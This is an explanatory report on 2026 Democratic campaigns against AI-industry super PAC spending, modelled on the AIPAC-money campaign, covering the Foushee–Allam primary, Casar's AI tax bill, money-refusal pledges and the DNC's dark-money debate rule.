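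Schneider wanted to change the law on dark money so that the same rules would apply to every group. Ford, who beat AIPAC's candidate in Chicago, had reached a similar view after a cryptocurrency super PAC spent nearly $2.5 million against him.

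## How the same tactics were applied to AI super PACs

Justice Democrats, a founding member of the Reject AIPAC coalition, used the same methods against the AI industry in early 2026. Its communications director, Andrabi (2026), argued in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, published in The Nation on 24 March, that AI companies had copied AIPAC's way of flooding Democratic primaries with money, through super PACs that had uninformative names and ran advertisements that did not mention AI. He saw AIPAC, cryptocurrency and AI as the same kind of right-wing lobby, all helping "the weakest Democrats in the bluest seats".

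Andrabi credited organisers with making AIPAC toxic and wanted the left to organise against AI money too. This overstates their role, since their methods failed in 2024 and worked only after public opinion of Israel had fallen further. He admitted that the left was behind on policy. He proposed starting with Bernie Sanders's national moratorium on new AI data centres and eventually nationalising the industry.

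Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, took up the demand that spring. He introduced a bill to abolish super PACs and urged Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from AI-linked groups, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*.

### AI Money Watch

On 10 June the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, the campaign's version of the lists that had embarrassed recipients of AIPAC money. The website uses FEC filings to show how much LTF has spent for or against each candidate, and it marks the candidates LTF has endorsed. Visitors can share what they find on X and Instagram, according to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026).

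Common Dreams reported that the site covered 21 races and 13 endorsements at its launch. The three candidates with the most support were all Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. ($1.4 million) and Melissa Bean ($1.1 million) in Illinois, and Ritchie Torres in New York ($982,000). LTF had spent $5.7 million against Alex Bores, more than it had spent on those three combined. It had also supported Republicans, including Senator Lindsey Graham, but the Democratic names were more useful to Casar's side because Democratic primary voters could act on them.

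Demand Progress advertised the site as a guide to dark money, but that description isn't quite accurate, because FEC filings don't reveal who funds LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI. The site also leaves out every other AI network, including Meta's super PACs for state legislative races and the Anthropic-linked group that spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee.

Other trackers are broader. The AI news site Transformer follows PACs from across the industry, transfers between them and donations by AI companies' employees, according to its *About This Tracker*. A project of Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, lists cryptocurrency and AI money by candidate, including direct contributions. A candidate may therefore appear to have AI money behind them on one site but not on another.

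LTF has responded to critics by saying it supports the right kind of regulation, including rules to protect children and privacy. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC, in an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that Congress should settle the rules urgently because people were adopting AI "quickly, at scale". LTF's Democratic arm, Think Big, called Bores's state safety legislation "ideological and politically motivated". LTF backer Joe Lonsdale said such laws would make America lose to China.

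Colin McGlynn, an AI policy adviser at Demand Progress Action, was unpersuaded. He said that politicians like Torres, who favour some regulation, lose credibility if they take money from people who want none. His claim that the donors want no regulation is overstated, since Build American AI has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework for AI, but that framework would override state AI laws.

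### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar proposed an AI policy before he adopted his slogan about AIPAC. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), published in The American Prospect in May, he proposed taxing AI companies and using the money to employ people who lost their jobs to AI. He introduced the idea as a bill on 6 August with Foushee and Sara Jacobs of California. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 10044, was referred to two House committees.

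The tax would apply to large companies that develop foundation models (general-purpose AI models like those behind chatbots) or sell access to them. Each company would pay either a percentage of the value of its tokens (the small units of text AI companies use to measure use of their models) or a percentage of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is higher. The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

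At those starting rates, a company would owe more under the token calculation only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, so most companies would presumably pay on revenue. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he included both measures so that companies could not escape the tax by redefining a token. A company using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs.

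The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, nonprofits and educational institutions to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The jobs would have to be full time (at least 30 hours a week) and include health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

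Many economists would rather tax corporate profits than things businesses use to produce goods, such as AI, because a profit tax would let companies use AI freely and pay tax on what they earned from it. Casar replied that profits might have little to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI itself would bring in more as AI replaced more workers. He also accepted that taxing AI might slow its adoption, which he called "a feature as much as a bug".

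On MS NOW, Casar said Democrats who gave up the money would gain the votes of people who wanted AI rules. The bill gave candidates something to promise those voters, which refusing donations alone did not. In May he had also argued for acting soon because AI companies were already spending heavily on elections to influence which rules Congress considered, and would only become richer.

The AIPAC campaign had offered politicians a similar combination. Foushee, for example, renounced AIPAC's money and co-sponsored the Block the Bombs bill, which would restrict weapons sales to Israel. The two parts fit together less well in the AI version, because LTF's main goal is a federal override of state AI laws, which the tax doesn't address. A Democrat could support Casar's bill and still vote for everything LTF wants on state laws.

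The bill had little chance of passing while Republicans controlled the House, so in 2026 it mainly showed where its sponsors stood. It was part of a wider programme. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) reported that Casar was promoting limits on AI surveillance and that progressives' proposals included a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

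### What carried over from the AIPAC campaign

Naming the spender was the easiest tactic to reuse, because campaigners could do it as soon as an advertisement appeared. The argument about Republican donors also suited AI super PACs. Common Dreams described Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and Lonsdale as leading donors to Donald Trump's movement. AIPAC's Republican endorsements had been a side effect of its work on Israel, whereas LTF's donors supported a president who shared LTF's aim of overriding state AI laws. The argument is weaker against Anthropic, which had quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration over military use of its models, although Public First's network ran advertisements for two Republican senators.

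The campaign against AI money was much more loosely organised than Reject AIPAC, which had a formal membership, a shared pledge and a budget. It included the April letter from advocacy groups, a local petition in North Carolina and separate appeals from Sanders and Casar. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York congresswoman, also called for a pledge. These groups and politicians were not all referring to the same money.

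Progressives also lacked a fund of their own to match LTF. A new super PAC, American Priorities, had started spending against AIPAC's candidates in February 2026. But the main fund opposing LTF was Public First, and some of its donors worked for an AI company, so candidates who objected to all AI money could not turn to it for help.

Some House Democrats gave up AIPAC's money after accepting it for years. The AI campaign had few similar renunciations to publicise, because AI super PACs were too new for many politicians to have taken their money for long.

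### AI money compared with AIPAC money

AI super PACs and pro-Israel groups both spent heavily on primaries in safe Democratic seats, and both ran advertisements about subjects other than AI or Israel. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, whom Common Dreams quoted when the tracker launched, thought an unpopular industry would inevitably advertise this way. He expected LTF to attack opponents over unrelated subjects, as cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups had done.

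Cooper's explanation fits LTF better than it fits Public First, whose cause is popular. According to Andrabi, the advertisements for Valerie Foushee did not mention AI either. They presented her as an opponent of Trump and his immigration enforcement, which was close to what her campaign had asked for. American campaigns can't coordinate with super PACs, but many publish a "red box" on their websites with the message they would like outside groups to use. Foushee's campaign wrote in its red box that voters needed to see on television that she was fighting the administration's "attack on democracy" and its corruption. An advertisement may therefore leave out its sponsor's cause simply because it follows the message the candidate's campaign has published.

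The two cases also differ greatly, starting with how well voters knew the donors. AIPAC had lobbied for decades and spent heavily in two election cycles, 2022 and 2024, before its support became a serious liability. LTF was less than a year old when Casar predicted that its support would become one too. In March, Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, doubted that AI money would become as toxic among Democrats. In NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*, he said that it "doesn't carry the same negative connotation", at least for the party's progressive wing.

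Democrats had also disagreed over yes-or-no questions about Israel, such as whether to keep sending weapons, and a voter could reasonably guess a candidate's answer from AIPAC's support. Nearly every Democrat says they want to regulate AI, but they disagree about how much. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, for example, want to halt data centre construction, but their ally Ro Khanna of California does not go that far. Voters can therefore tell less from AI money about how a candidate will vote.

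In the Bores primary, one AI network supported Bores and another opposed him, so a voter who wanted to punish AI money would have had trouble deciding how to vote. The campaign against AIPAC money never had to deal with an industry spending against itself on that scale. Molly White said in Michigan Public that the conflict between the AI networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, promised on election night not to take his cues from either company.

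In one way AI companies are an easier target, because their critics run no risk of echoing old accusations about Jewish loyalty.

### Foushee against Allam

These tactics were tested in North Carolina's 4th District, which includes Durham and Chapel Hill, before Andrabi wrote his article. Foushee first won the seat in 2022, beating Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, by about ten percentage points. She had help from AIPAC and a little over $1 million in support from a super PAC tied to the cryptocurrency financier Sam Bankman-Fried (Dayen, The American Prospect, 20 February 2026).

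Allam ran again in the March 2026 primary. Around the time she entered the race, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, made Foushee a co-chair of the party's new commission on AI. Residents were already fighting a proposed data centre near the town of Apex that would use about 300 megawatts. One opponent said this was three times the annual use of the surrounding communities. In a January poll for Justice Democrats, 63% of likely primary voters said AI data centres hurt their community. The group was supporting Allam, but the local protests suggest the concern was real.

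At a public meeting on AI in late January, high school students asked Foushee to promise not to accept money from the AI lobby. When one of them followed her out to repeat the question, she answered, "I haven't pledged anything." About 250 voters then wrote to the candidates asking them to refuse donations and super PAC support from large technology companies, especially AI companies and their executives, and Allam agreed.

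On the weekend of 21 February, Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic super PAC, began spending for Foushee. Until then, outside groups had favoured Allam by more than ten to one. The PAC spent about $1.6 million in total. Some reports give $1.3 million, probably because they leave out the first instalment. The Downballot's *A vulnerable House Democrat just got a late infusion of support* counted $1.3 million on top of nearly $300,000.

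Allam immediately attacked the money, saying at a rally in Apex that the group's donors were trying to clean up their image. Five days before the vote, Justice Democrats used the spending to raise money for her in an email titled *Don't let an AI super PAC buy this election* (2026). Then the United States and Israel attacked Iran, reportedly with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and Allam said in her last advertisement that the company supporting Foushee had "powered Trump's attacks on Iran". Few voters could have had strong feelings about a group called Jobs and Democracy, so she tied it to a war they cared about.

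Foushee used the same tactic in return. In her red box, she accused Allam of having more than a million dollars of "dark money" behind her, and she complained about attacks from out-of-state groups. American Priorities alone eventually spent nearly $1 million supporting Allam. Asked about it, Allam told INDY Week that she opposed corporate PACs and that the law did not allow her to know the details of independent spending on her behalf. She was right about the law, which also applied to Foushee and the spending by Jobs and Democracy.

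Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, or one percentage point. Allam conceded, claiming that the AI lobby had "bought its first seat in Congress". The margin was small enough that $1.6 million of advertising could easily have decided the result, but so could several other factors. *AIPAC Donor-Tied Group Drops Six Figures for Foushee* (Moore, 2026) reports that another super PAC, with ties to a billionaire AIPAC donor, had spent $600,000 on Foushee. The state's governor and the Congressional Progressive Caucus also supported her, while Ocasio-Cortez declined to endorse Allam.

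The pattern of voting also makes Allam's claim harder to prove. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) reported that Foushee did much better in early and postal votes, while Allam surged among in-person voters in Wake County, where the data centre would stand. People probably cast some of the early and postal votes before most of the advertisements ran. Attacks on AI money may have helped Allam come so close, but she lost, and Foushee had refused to make the promise the students wanted.

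### Whether to refuse money that favours regulation

Five months later, Foushee joined Casar in sponsoring the AI tax. On the day they introduced it, Casar told Democrats to reject Leading the Future and donors who opposed regulation. Andrabi had already written that any candidate with AI super PAC support, which Foushee had received, was complicit in Trump's wars "no matter what votes they take".

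Casar and Demand Progress judge money by what the donor wants, while Andrabi, Allam and the Durham voters judge it by its source. Dayen (2026), in a second article on the race, gave the best reason for the stricter rule of judging by source. Jobs and Democracy supported Foushee, and Public First was also advertising for Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, so two of the three leaders of the Democrats' AI commission were benefiting from money linked to a company they might regulate. That is a conflict of interest even if the company's proposals are good. In North Carolina, the money also helped Foushee, who did not want a moratorium on data centres, against Allam, who did.

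Public First says it exists to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. On its website, Jobs and Democracy promised to help Democrats "who put people before Big Tech". Public First's leader, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, has conceded that LTF has far more money but argues that his side needs less because the public agrees with it. In June, Public First's organisers attributed a surge in donations to a backlash against pro-industry super PACs, Axios reported. If they were right, the anger Casar wanted to direct at AI money was also helping to fund an AI super PAC network.

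Anthropic defends its gifts partly by pointing to their purpose. When it made the first one, Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, and that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". By July it wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, including its own. Some of its other aims, such as tighter controls on chip exports, would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

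Anthropic's other defence is that its money did not pay for election campaigns. Most coverage of the North Carolina race, including Andrabi's article, called Jobs and Democracy Anthropic's super PAC. But in April the company said it had barred the use of its $20 million to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. This left it unclear who had provided the $3.48 million that the network's super PACs had spent by then, nearly half of it on Foushee. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had mentioned the restriction earlier, although many news reports had assumed there was none.

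The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit like Public First Action can generally spend on elections as long as that remains less than half of its total spending. Each dollar from Anthropic that pays for public education therefore allows the group to spend almost another dollar on elections, if someone else provides it. Some of Anthropic's staff did give money for elections. Dario Amodei gave Public First's super PAC $1 million, and five other employees gave it more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The phrase "Anthropic's super PAC" misdescribes the company's own donations, but the super PAC does have a connection to Anthropic.

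Andrabi's position is harder to derive from the AIPAC campaign than Casar's. Progressives never asked candidates to refuse all money from people who cared about Israel. J Street raised funds for Daniel Biss in Illinois and American Priorities spent on Allam, and few on the left objected, because those groups opposed AIPAC. By that precedent, Casar was right to single out LTF. But Anthropic, unlike J Street, sells a product that Congress is deciding how to regulate. Andrabi's argument is really the older one against corporate money, which applies to Anthropic regardless of the AIPAC precedent.

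Foushee's support for the tax, which would cost Anthropic money, counts against the idea that the company's allies had bought her. But Amodei had himself suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models, the same starting rate as in the bill, so she was hardly defying him. Allam offered another explanation on the night she conceded, saying that her movement had "pushed our incumbent" towards its values.

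## What refusing the money means, and which candidates refused

If Valerie Foushee had promised to refuse AI money, as Nida Allam did, Jobs and Democracy PAC could still have spent $1.6 million on advertisements for her. Her campaign could have returned a direct contribution, but she had no legal power to stop an independent expenditure and could only have said publicly that she didn't want it.

Even then, the spending may continue under another name. Denise Powell, a candidate for Congress in Nebraska, rejected the support of Democratic Majority for Israel, a pro-Israel political committee. The committee responded by moving its ad buy to another organisation, according to The American Prospect. LTF could easily do the same, since it already does its Democratic spending through Think Big.

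### What a candidate can refuse

A politician who claims to refuse AI money may mean several things. The most common promise is to reject contributions from certain companies, their executives or their PACs. Anyone can check this promise against campaign finance filings, but it covers fairly small sums. A traditional PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, while Think Big spent $292,419 on advertisements for Val Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman.

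The promise also covers only the donors it names. Jack Schlossberg, who ran for the same Manhattan seat as Alex Bores, told voters that he had not taken money from AI PACs. But Ron Conway, an OpenAI investor and one of LTF's first backers, had donated to his campaign, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Schlossberg's claim could still be true, because Conway is an individual, not a PAC.

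A candidate can instead disavow a super PAC's help by telling voters they don't want it, usually while condemning the group. This doesn't stop the ads by itself, but it may lead the group to reconsider, because a super PAC that wants the goodwill of a future member of Congress gains little by promoting someone who denounces it.

Declining an endorsement is a separate step. A group can endorse a candidate without asking, and it can advertise for someone who has turned its endorsement down. But candidates often have an earlier chance to refuse than they admit, because they can decline to fill out a group's questionnaire. Hoyle's office said that she learned of LTF's endorsement only when LTF published it, but also that she had filled out a questionnaire from LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI.

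Finally, opposing candidates can agree that each will pay a penalty when outside groups advertise on their behalf. Of these refusals, only this agreement penalizes candidates for independent expenditures.

### The People's Pledge

The best-known agreement of this kind is the People's Pledge, which Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Scott Brown, a Republican, signed in their 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts. The American Prospect reported that the pledge significantly reduced outside advertising there. Larry Cohen, a former president of the Communications Workers of America and a longtime Democratic National Committee official, has tried to revive it for Democratic primaries.

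In March 2026 Brad Lander, a former New York City comptroller, signed the pledge and challenged Rep. Dan Goldman, whom he hoped to unseat, to do the same. Candidates who sign agree to give campaign funds to charity when outside groups advertise for them. The Prospect puts the payment at 50% of the ad's cost if the advertiser is a registered PAC, and 75% if it is a "dark-money super PAC".

Suppose both men had signed and an outside group had then spent $1 million on advertisements for Goldman. His campaign would have owed a charity $500,000 at the lower rate or $750,000 at the higher one. The group would still have spent more on him than his campaign owed, but he would have given up money that he had to raise in limited amounts and could spend as he liked, in return for advertisements he didn't control. Many candidates would rather the group stayed away, especially at the higher rate, and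 a group that wanted to help Goldman would have to consider the damage to his budget.

Goldman did not sign. If Lander had kept to the terms alone and each man had received $1 million of outside advertising, Lander would have paid at least $500,000 and Goldman nothing. The pledge therefore makes financial sense only when both sides sign. Until then, a candidate who has signed can use it to embarrass one who hasn't.

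Lander used it that way, saying that Goldman had shown he was accountable to dark money. Goldman had countered by offering to "cease all negative messaging" and "publicly denounce super PAC spending". No super PAC had spent anything in the race at that point, so this would have been a disavowal with no money at stake, though the Prospect thought the argument alone might make a super PAC hesitate.

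Other Democrats had the same problem in crowded primaries, where one candidate with a rich supporter can undermine the agreement by not joining it. Troy Jackson, a candidate for governor of Maine, and Wala Blegay, who was running for Steny Hoyer's House seat in Maryland, both signed and asked their rivals to do the same.

The two rates could also be hard to apply. The higher rate presumably applies to groups whose money comes from hidden sources. LTF's main donors are public, so it would probably get the lower rate. Elect Chicago Women, the AIPAC-linked group in Illinois, revealed its donors only after the primary, so nobody could have known which rate to charge before then.

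A hostile group could use the pledge against a candidate by spending money to support them. At the 75% rate, Bushra Amiwala would have owed $900,000 for the $1.2 million that another AIPAC-linked group spent promoting her in Illinois, unless the agreement made an exception for unwanted help.

The People's Pledge isn't specific to AI and applies regardless of what the spender wants, so it would charge a candidate for Public First's advertisements just as it would for LTF's. It is closer to Andrabi's position than to Casar's, but candidates who sign it refuse more than either man asked.

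### Pledges that don't cover AI super PACs

On 26 March 2026, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called on politicians, particularly Democrats, to pledge not to take AI money. The day before, she had helped present the proposed moratorium on data centres, which she said could end once companies provided their own energy and paid for infrastructure. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative running for Congress, answered her post with "Yes!!!!!!!!", according to Political Bytes (2026). His reply left open whether he would refuse money from AI executives, their PACs or only their super PACs.

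An older pledge, No Big Tech Money, has much more precise terms. Candidates who sign it agree not to accept contributions of more than $200 from the corporate PACs, lobbyists or top executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. No Big Tech Money's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the executives as those each company must name in its annual filings, typically the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the next three highest-paid. Ordinary employees can give freely. The pledge covers only future contributions, and the organisers consider it lifelong.

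The organisers don't monitor every contribution. If someone reports a violation, they investigate and give the candidate a week to return the money. A candidate can instead give the same amount to an outside group that campaigns against technology monopolies. Anyone who does neither comes off the list.

These rules are clear but have little effect on the AI super PACs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz are not on the list of companies, so a signer could accept a cheque from Greg Brockman or Marc Andreessen. The pledge covers contributions, not independent expenditures, so a super PAC funded by Meta could spend $1 million on a signer's race without the signer breaking the pledge. The organisers took their definition of a large technology company from an antitrust bill and mainly want to free candidates to act against monopolies.

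Some Democrats have made a separate promise about AI policy. More than 15 candidates signed the AI Pact, whose five commitments include mandatory safety reviews for AI models and the right to sue over harm the models cause. The signers include Pearson, Texas gubernatorial candidate Gina Hinojosa, and Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, according to a WIRED article reposted by Fast Feed. None of the commitments the article describes involves refusing money.

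Dozens of Democrats have also promised to reject corporate PAC money, but they can keep that promise while LTF advertises for them. Counting them as opponents of AI money would make Casar's campaign look far larger than it was.

Their promises also have a gap. Members of Congress run "leadership PACs", committees that raise money for their party's other candidates. Kalra (2026) found in *How Corporate PAC Money Gets to Democrats Who Swore It Off* that many of these committees accept large donations from corporate PACs and then contribute to Democrats who have sworn off corporate PAC money. AI companies could use the same route, so a strict pledge would also have to cover money that has passed through a colleague's PAC.

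### The pledge against Leading the Future

One pledge does name LTF. The organisers of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, created it with a coalition of more than 50 groups, including Sunrise, Indivisible and End Citizens United. QuitGPT's page *Bleeding the Future* calls it "a simple pledge: REJECT Leading the Future" and lists the organisations, candidates and elected officials who have taken it. The page cites reporting from May 2026, so the pledge probably began around then or later.

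Action Network's petition for supporters, *No AI money in politics*, states the demand more fully. It asks people to tell politicians to "reject all funding" from LTF and publicly condemn its efforts to undermine laws that protect Americans from AI. A candidate can carry out only the condemnation, so in practice this is a pledge to disavow LTF.

The organisers call LTF "the worst of the worst" because of its size, its donors' support for Trump and its agenda. Their demand lets candidates accept help from Public First. Casar followed the same rule when he named LTF in August. But some people in the coalition want a broader demand. Voters of Tomorrow, a youth group, objected to "proxy wars between AI companies" and wanted to keep AI money in general away from politicians.

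The pledge also leaves open whether signers should refuse direct contributions from LTF's donors. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts senator, said that Congress needed to reject money from LTF and from "the MAGA tech oligarchs who fund it". Casar likewise spoke of rejecting support from billionaires. If they meant this literally, they would have to return any personal cheque from Brockman, which the petition's wording doesn't require.

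The table lists politicians who made a specific commitment about AI money or AI super PACs. QuitGPT lists its signers without dates.

| Politician | Office held or sought | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Markey | US senator, Massachusetts | Signed the pledge to reject LTF |
| Greg Casar | US representative, Texas | Signed the pledge to reject LTF |
| Pat Ryan | US representative, New York | Signed the pledge to reject LTF |
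| Angela Gonzales-Torres | Candidate, California's 34th District | Signed the pledge to reject LTF |
| Tom Perriello | Candidate, Virginia's 5th District | Signed the pledge to reject LTF |
| Nida Allam | Candidate, North Carolina's 4th District | Agreed before the 3 March primary to refuse donations and super PAC support from large technology companies, especially AI companies and their executives |
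| Jack Schlossberg | Candidate, New York's 12th District | Said before the 23 June primary that he had not accepted AI PAC money |
| Paul Kendrick | Candidate, Illinois House of Representatives | Told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want support from Making Our Tomorrow, a state PAC funded by Meta |

Allam lost her primary, and Schlossberg lost his to Micah Lasher. Neither result shows whether their promises helped or hurt them, because both faced strong opponents and spending was heavy in both races.

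Most of these politicians gave up very little by refusing the money. Markey, Casar and Ryan had criticized the industry, so LTF had no obvious reason to support them, and neither AI network was advertising for Allam. Kendrick's case is different, because Transformer presents his statement as a response to help that had become embarrassing in Illinois state races.

A pledge can still matter when the signer has nothing to lose, because they can use it against an opponent. Gonzales-Torres was running in the district of Jimmy Gomez, an incumbent LTF had endorsed. She said that any elected official who accepted LTF's money had "sided with those profiting off our pain". Gomez also appears in Guardrails Alliance's *The endorsed · Class of 2026*, a satirical web page about Democrats with LTF's endorsement. Campaigners had used AIPAC's support in the same way, making incumbents in safe Democratic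 seats answer for it.

### Candidates who kept LTF's support

Fourteen organisations wrote to Gomez and four other House Democrats on 15 April, asking them to reject LTF's endorsement. The others were Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Sam Liccardo of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), came from technology watchdogs, parents' groups, disability advocates and environmentalists, so the demand had support well beyond the left of the party.

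The organisations focused mostly on LTF's links to Trump. They wrote that his allies at OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz had given LTF more than $50 million while profiting from government contracts. They also warned that overriding state AI laws would remove protections for children and consumers. They argued that disavowing LTF would "send a powerful signal".

Refusing only LTF's support might change little. Gottheimer, for example, would still have had Public First's advertisements if he had done what the letter asked.

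LTF then endorsed Hoyle, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, apparently after the April letter, which doesn't mention them. Axios reported that all three had said AI needed regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. Because of those views, endorsing them supported LTF's claim to be building a broad coalition for federal rules, which is harder to attack than a campaign for no rules at all.

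Menendez's representatives didn't respond when Transformer asked about the endorsement. A spokesman for Torres replied but didn't answer specific questions about it. Neither Menendez nor Torres publicly refused LTF's help, though that doesn't show they valued it.

In the first of several answers, Hoyle said that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people" and that she did not support innovation at the cost of people's well-being. Her spokesman, Edward Walrod, added that she had not sought the endorsement and did not actively seek support from groups that failed to "advance the common good". Transformer took this as an attempt by Hoyle to distance herself somewhat from LTF, which would have made her the first candidate to do so publicly after receiving its endorsement.

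She had good reason to be uncomfortable. In 2025 she had called the White House's attempt to override state AI laws through the defence bill a "Big Tech backroom deal". LTF had supported that attempt. Her district was safely Democratic, and its voters responded to appeals to working people. Melissa Bird, one of two progressives running against her in the primary, was already promising to fight data centres and criticising her for taking corporate PAC money.

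Shortly after Transformer asked LTF for comment, Hoyle changed her statement to say that she refused to ignore the industry and that workers needed a seat at the table. After further revisions, she called for clear federal rules and said LTF had endorsed her because it was "working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation". The timing suggests that LTF may have objected to her first answer, but she may simply have realised how it would read.

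Walrod then said that, as far as Hoyle's office knew, LTF had neither given Hoyle money nor spent any on her: "There's no finances to necessarily reject here." By then, Think Big had disclosed spending $292,419 on advertisements for her. Transformer acknowledged that her staff might not have known that LTF funded Think Big. Either way, LTF's use of separate names let her office deny that LTF had spent anything while its affiliate was paying for advertisements for her. A candidate whose pledge named only LTF could use the same excuse.

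Hoyle was the strong favourite in her primary, so she probably didn't need LTF's advertisements. Her return to its side suggests that candidates may keep a super PAC's support both for its money and to avoid making an enemy of a group that can spend millions against them. LTF was spending heavily against Bores at the time, and by late June it had become involved in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

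Candidates also risked criticism for accepting help from Public First, the other AI network. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote the state's AI transparency law, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress with its support. His opponent Saikat Chakrabarti criticised him for that support, even though Wiener had done more than almost any other candidate to regulate AI companies.

### How party leaders responded

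House leaders let Democrats backed by AI super PACs, including Foushee and Gottheimer, help lead the party's AI commission. In September, Goldstein (2026) argued in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that donors seemed to be trying to influence the commission's recommendations. That same month, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress needed to regulate AI.

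Jeffries also has a leadership PAC that donates to Democrats in swing districts, as do Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, the next two Democrats in the House leadership. This gives party leaders a practical reason to be wary of broad bans, because a ban based on the original source of each donation could restrict their own committees.

Senators Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley, Tina Smith, Peter Welch and Chris Van Hollen pressed Democratic Party leaders to make candidates in the 2026 primaries swear off super PACs backed by billionaires and corporations, Common Dreams reported. State parties in Arizona and North Carolina had already passed resolutions to limit big money in their primaries, but outside groups still spent millions of dollars on the North Carolina race between Foushee and Allam.

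On 23 November 2026, after the midterms, the DNC adopted a binding rule that applies only to the 2028 presidential primary. To join the party's 12 debates, which begin in June 2027, candidates must "sign and follow" a Fair Campaign Practices Pledge to denounce dark money spending, according to Inquisitr's *DNC sets 12 presidential debates with first dark-money pledge requirement* (2026). Moore (2026), in *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money*, says the rule covers advertisements from super PACs as well as from nonprofits that hide their donors. Otterbein's *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups* (2026) reports that candidates must also disavow cooperation with such groups.

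The rule penalizes candidates for staying silent, which usually carries no penalty. Schneid (2026) points out in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* that the DNC can bar candidates from its debates if they fail to denounce certain advertisements, but the groups behind those advertisements can keep spending. For a little-known candidate, losing a place in the debates could be worse than losing a super PAC's help, but a famous candidate with a rich supporter might give up the debates to keep that support.

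Casar and his fellow co-chairs of the Congressional Progressive Caucus's PAC, Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal, welcomed the rule. In a statement collected in DNC's *WTAS* (2026), they called it "a first step," urged all 2028 candidates to sign, and asked Congress to ban super PACs. Sanders wanted the party to extend the rule to House and Senate races, where nearly all of the AI money discussed here went.

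Casar's campaign deserves little credit for the rule. Ken Martin had run for DNC chair on reducing the party's reliance on rich donors. In August 2025, the month LTF launched, the DNC approved his resolution against unlimited corporate and dark money in the presidential primary. The rule also goes further than Casar did in August 2026, because it applies to super PACs on every side of the AI debate.

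### Whether refusing help disarms Democrats

The main practical objection is that a candidate who refuses outside help will face opponents who accept it. Chastain (2026), in *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless*, reported that Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, and other Democrats doubted whether candidates could risk denouncing super PACs that could still spend against them.

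Lauer (2026), in *Can Democrats stop 'dark money' by denouncing it?*, argues nearly the opposite, that denunciations can't stop independent spending. She also considers the DNC's pledge a threat to freedom of association. A pledge puts a candidate at a disadvantage only if friendly groups respect it and hostile groups don't. If Lauer is right about the spending, friendly groups will keep advertising for candidates who denounce them, so Emanuel has less to worry about.

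A candidate who refuses AI money could easily lose supportive spending and still face attacks. A super PAC that agrees with the candidate may stay out of the race on request, but one that wants to defeat them has no reason to. The loss would be greatest for candidates who face heavy opposing spending. If Bores had refused all AI money, including Public First's, he would have had to answer LTF's attacks with money raised under legal contribution limits.

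Casar's version avoids most of this problem because a Democrat who rejects LTF can still accept help from Public First, unions or party committees. LTF was also unlikely to help most of the people who signed the pledge. Emanuel's objection is stronger against stricter refusals.

Cohen's answer is to limit the refusal to primaries. In the open letter he organised, donors accept that outside money "may be necessary in general elections" against Republicans, but see "no justification" for it when Democrats are choosing their own candidate. A Democrat then wins the seat whichever candidate the primary voters choose, so the party loses nothing by doing without super PACs. A candidate can still lose, as the example of Lander and Goldman shows, unless every serious opponent agrees to the same terms. Cohen's donors tried to press candidates to agree by suggesting that they might stop giving to those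 who wouldn't sign.

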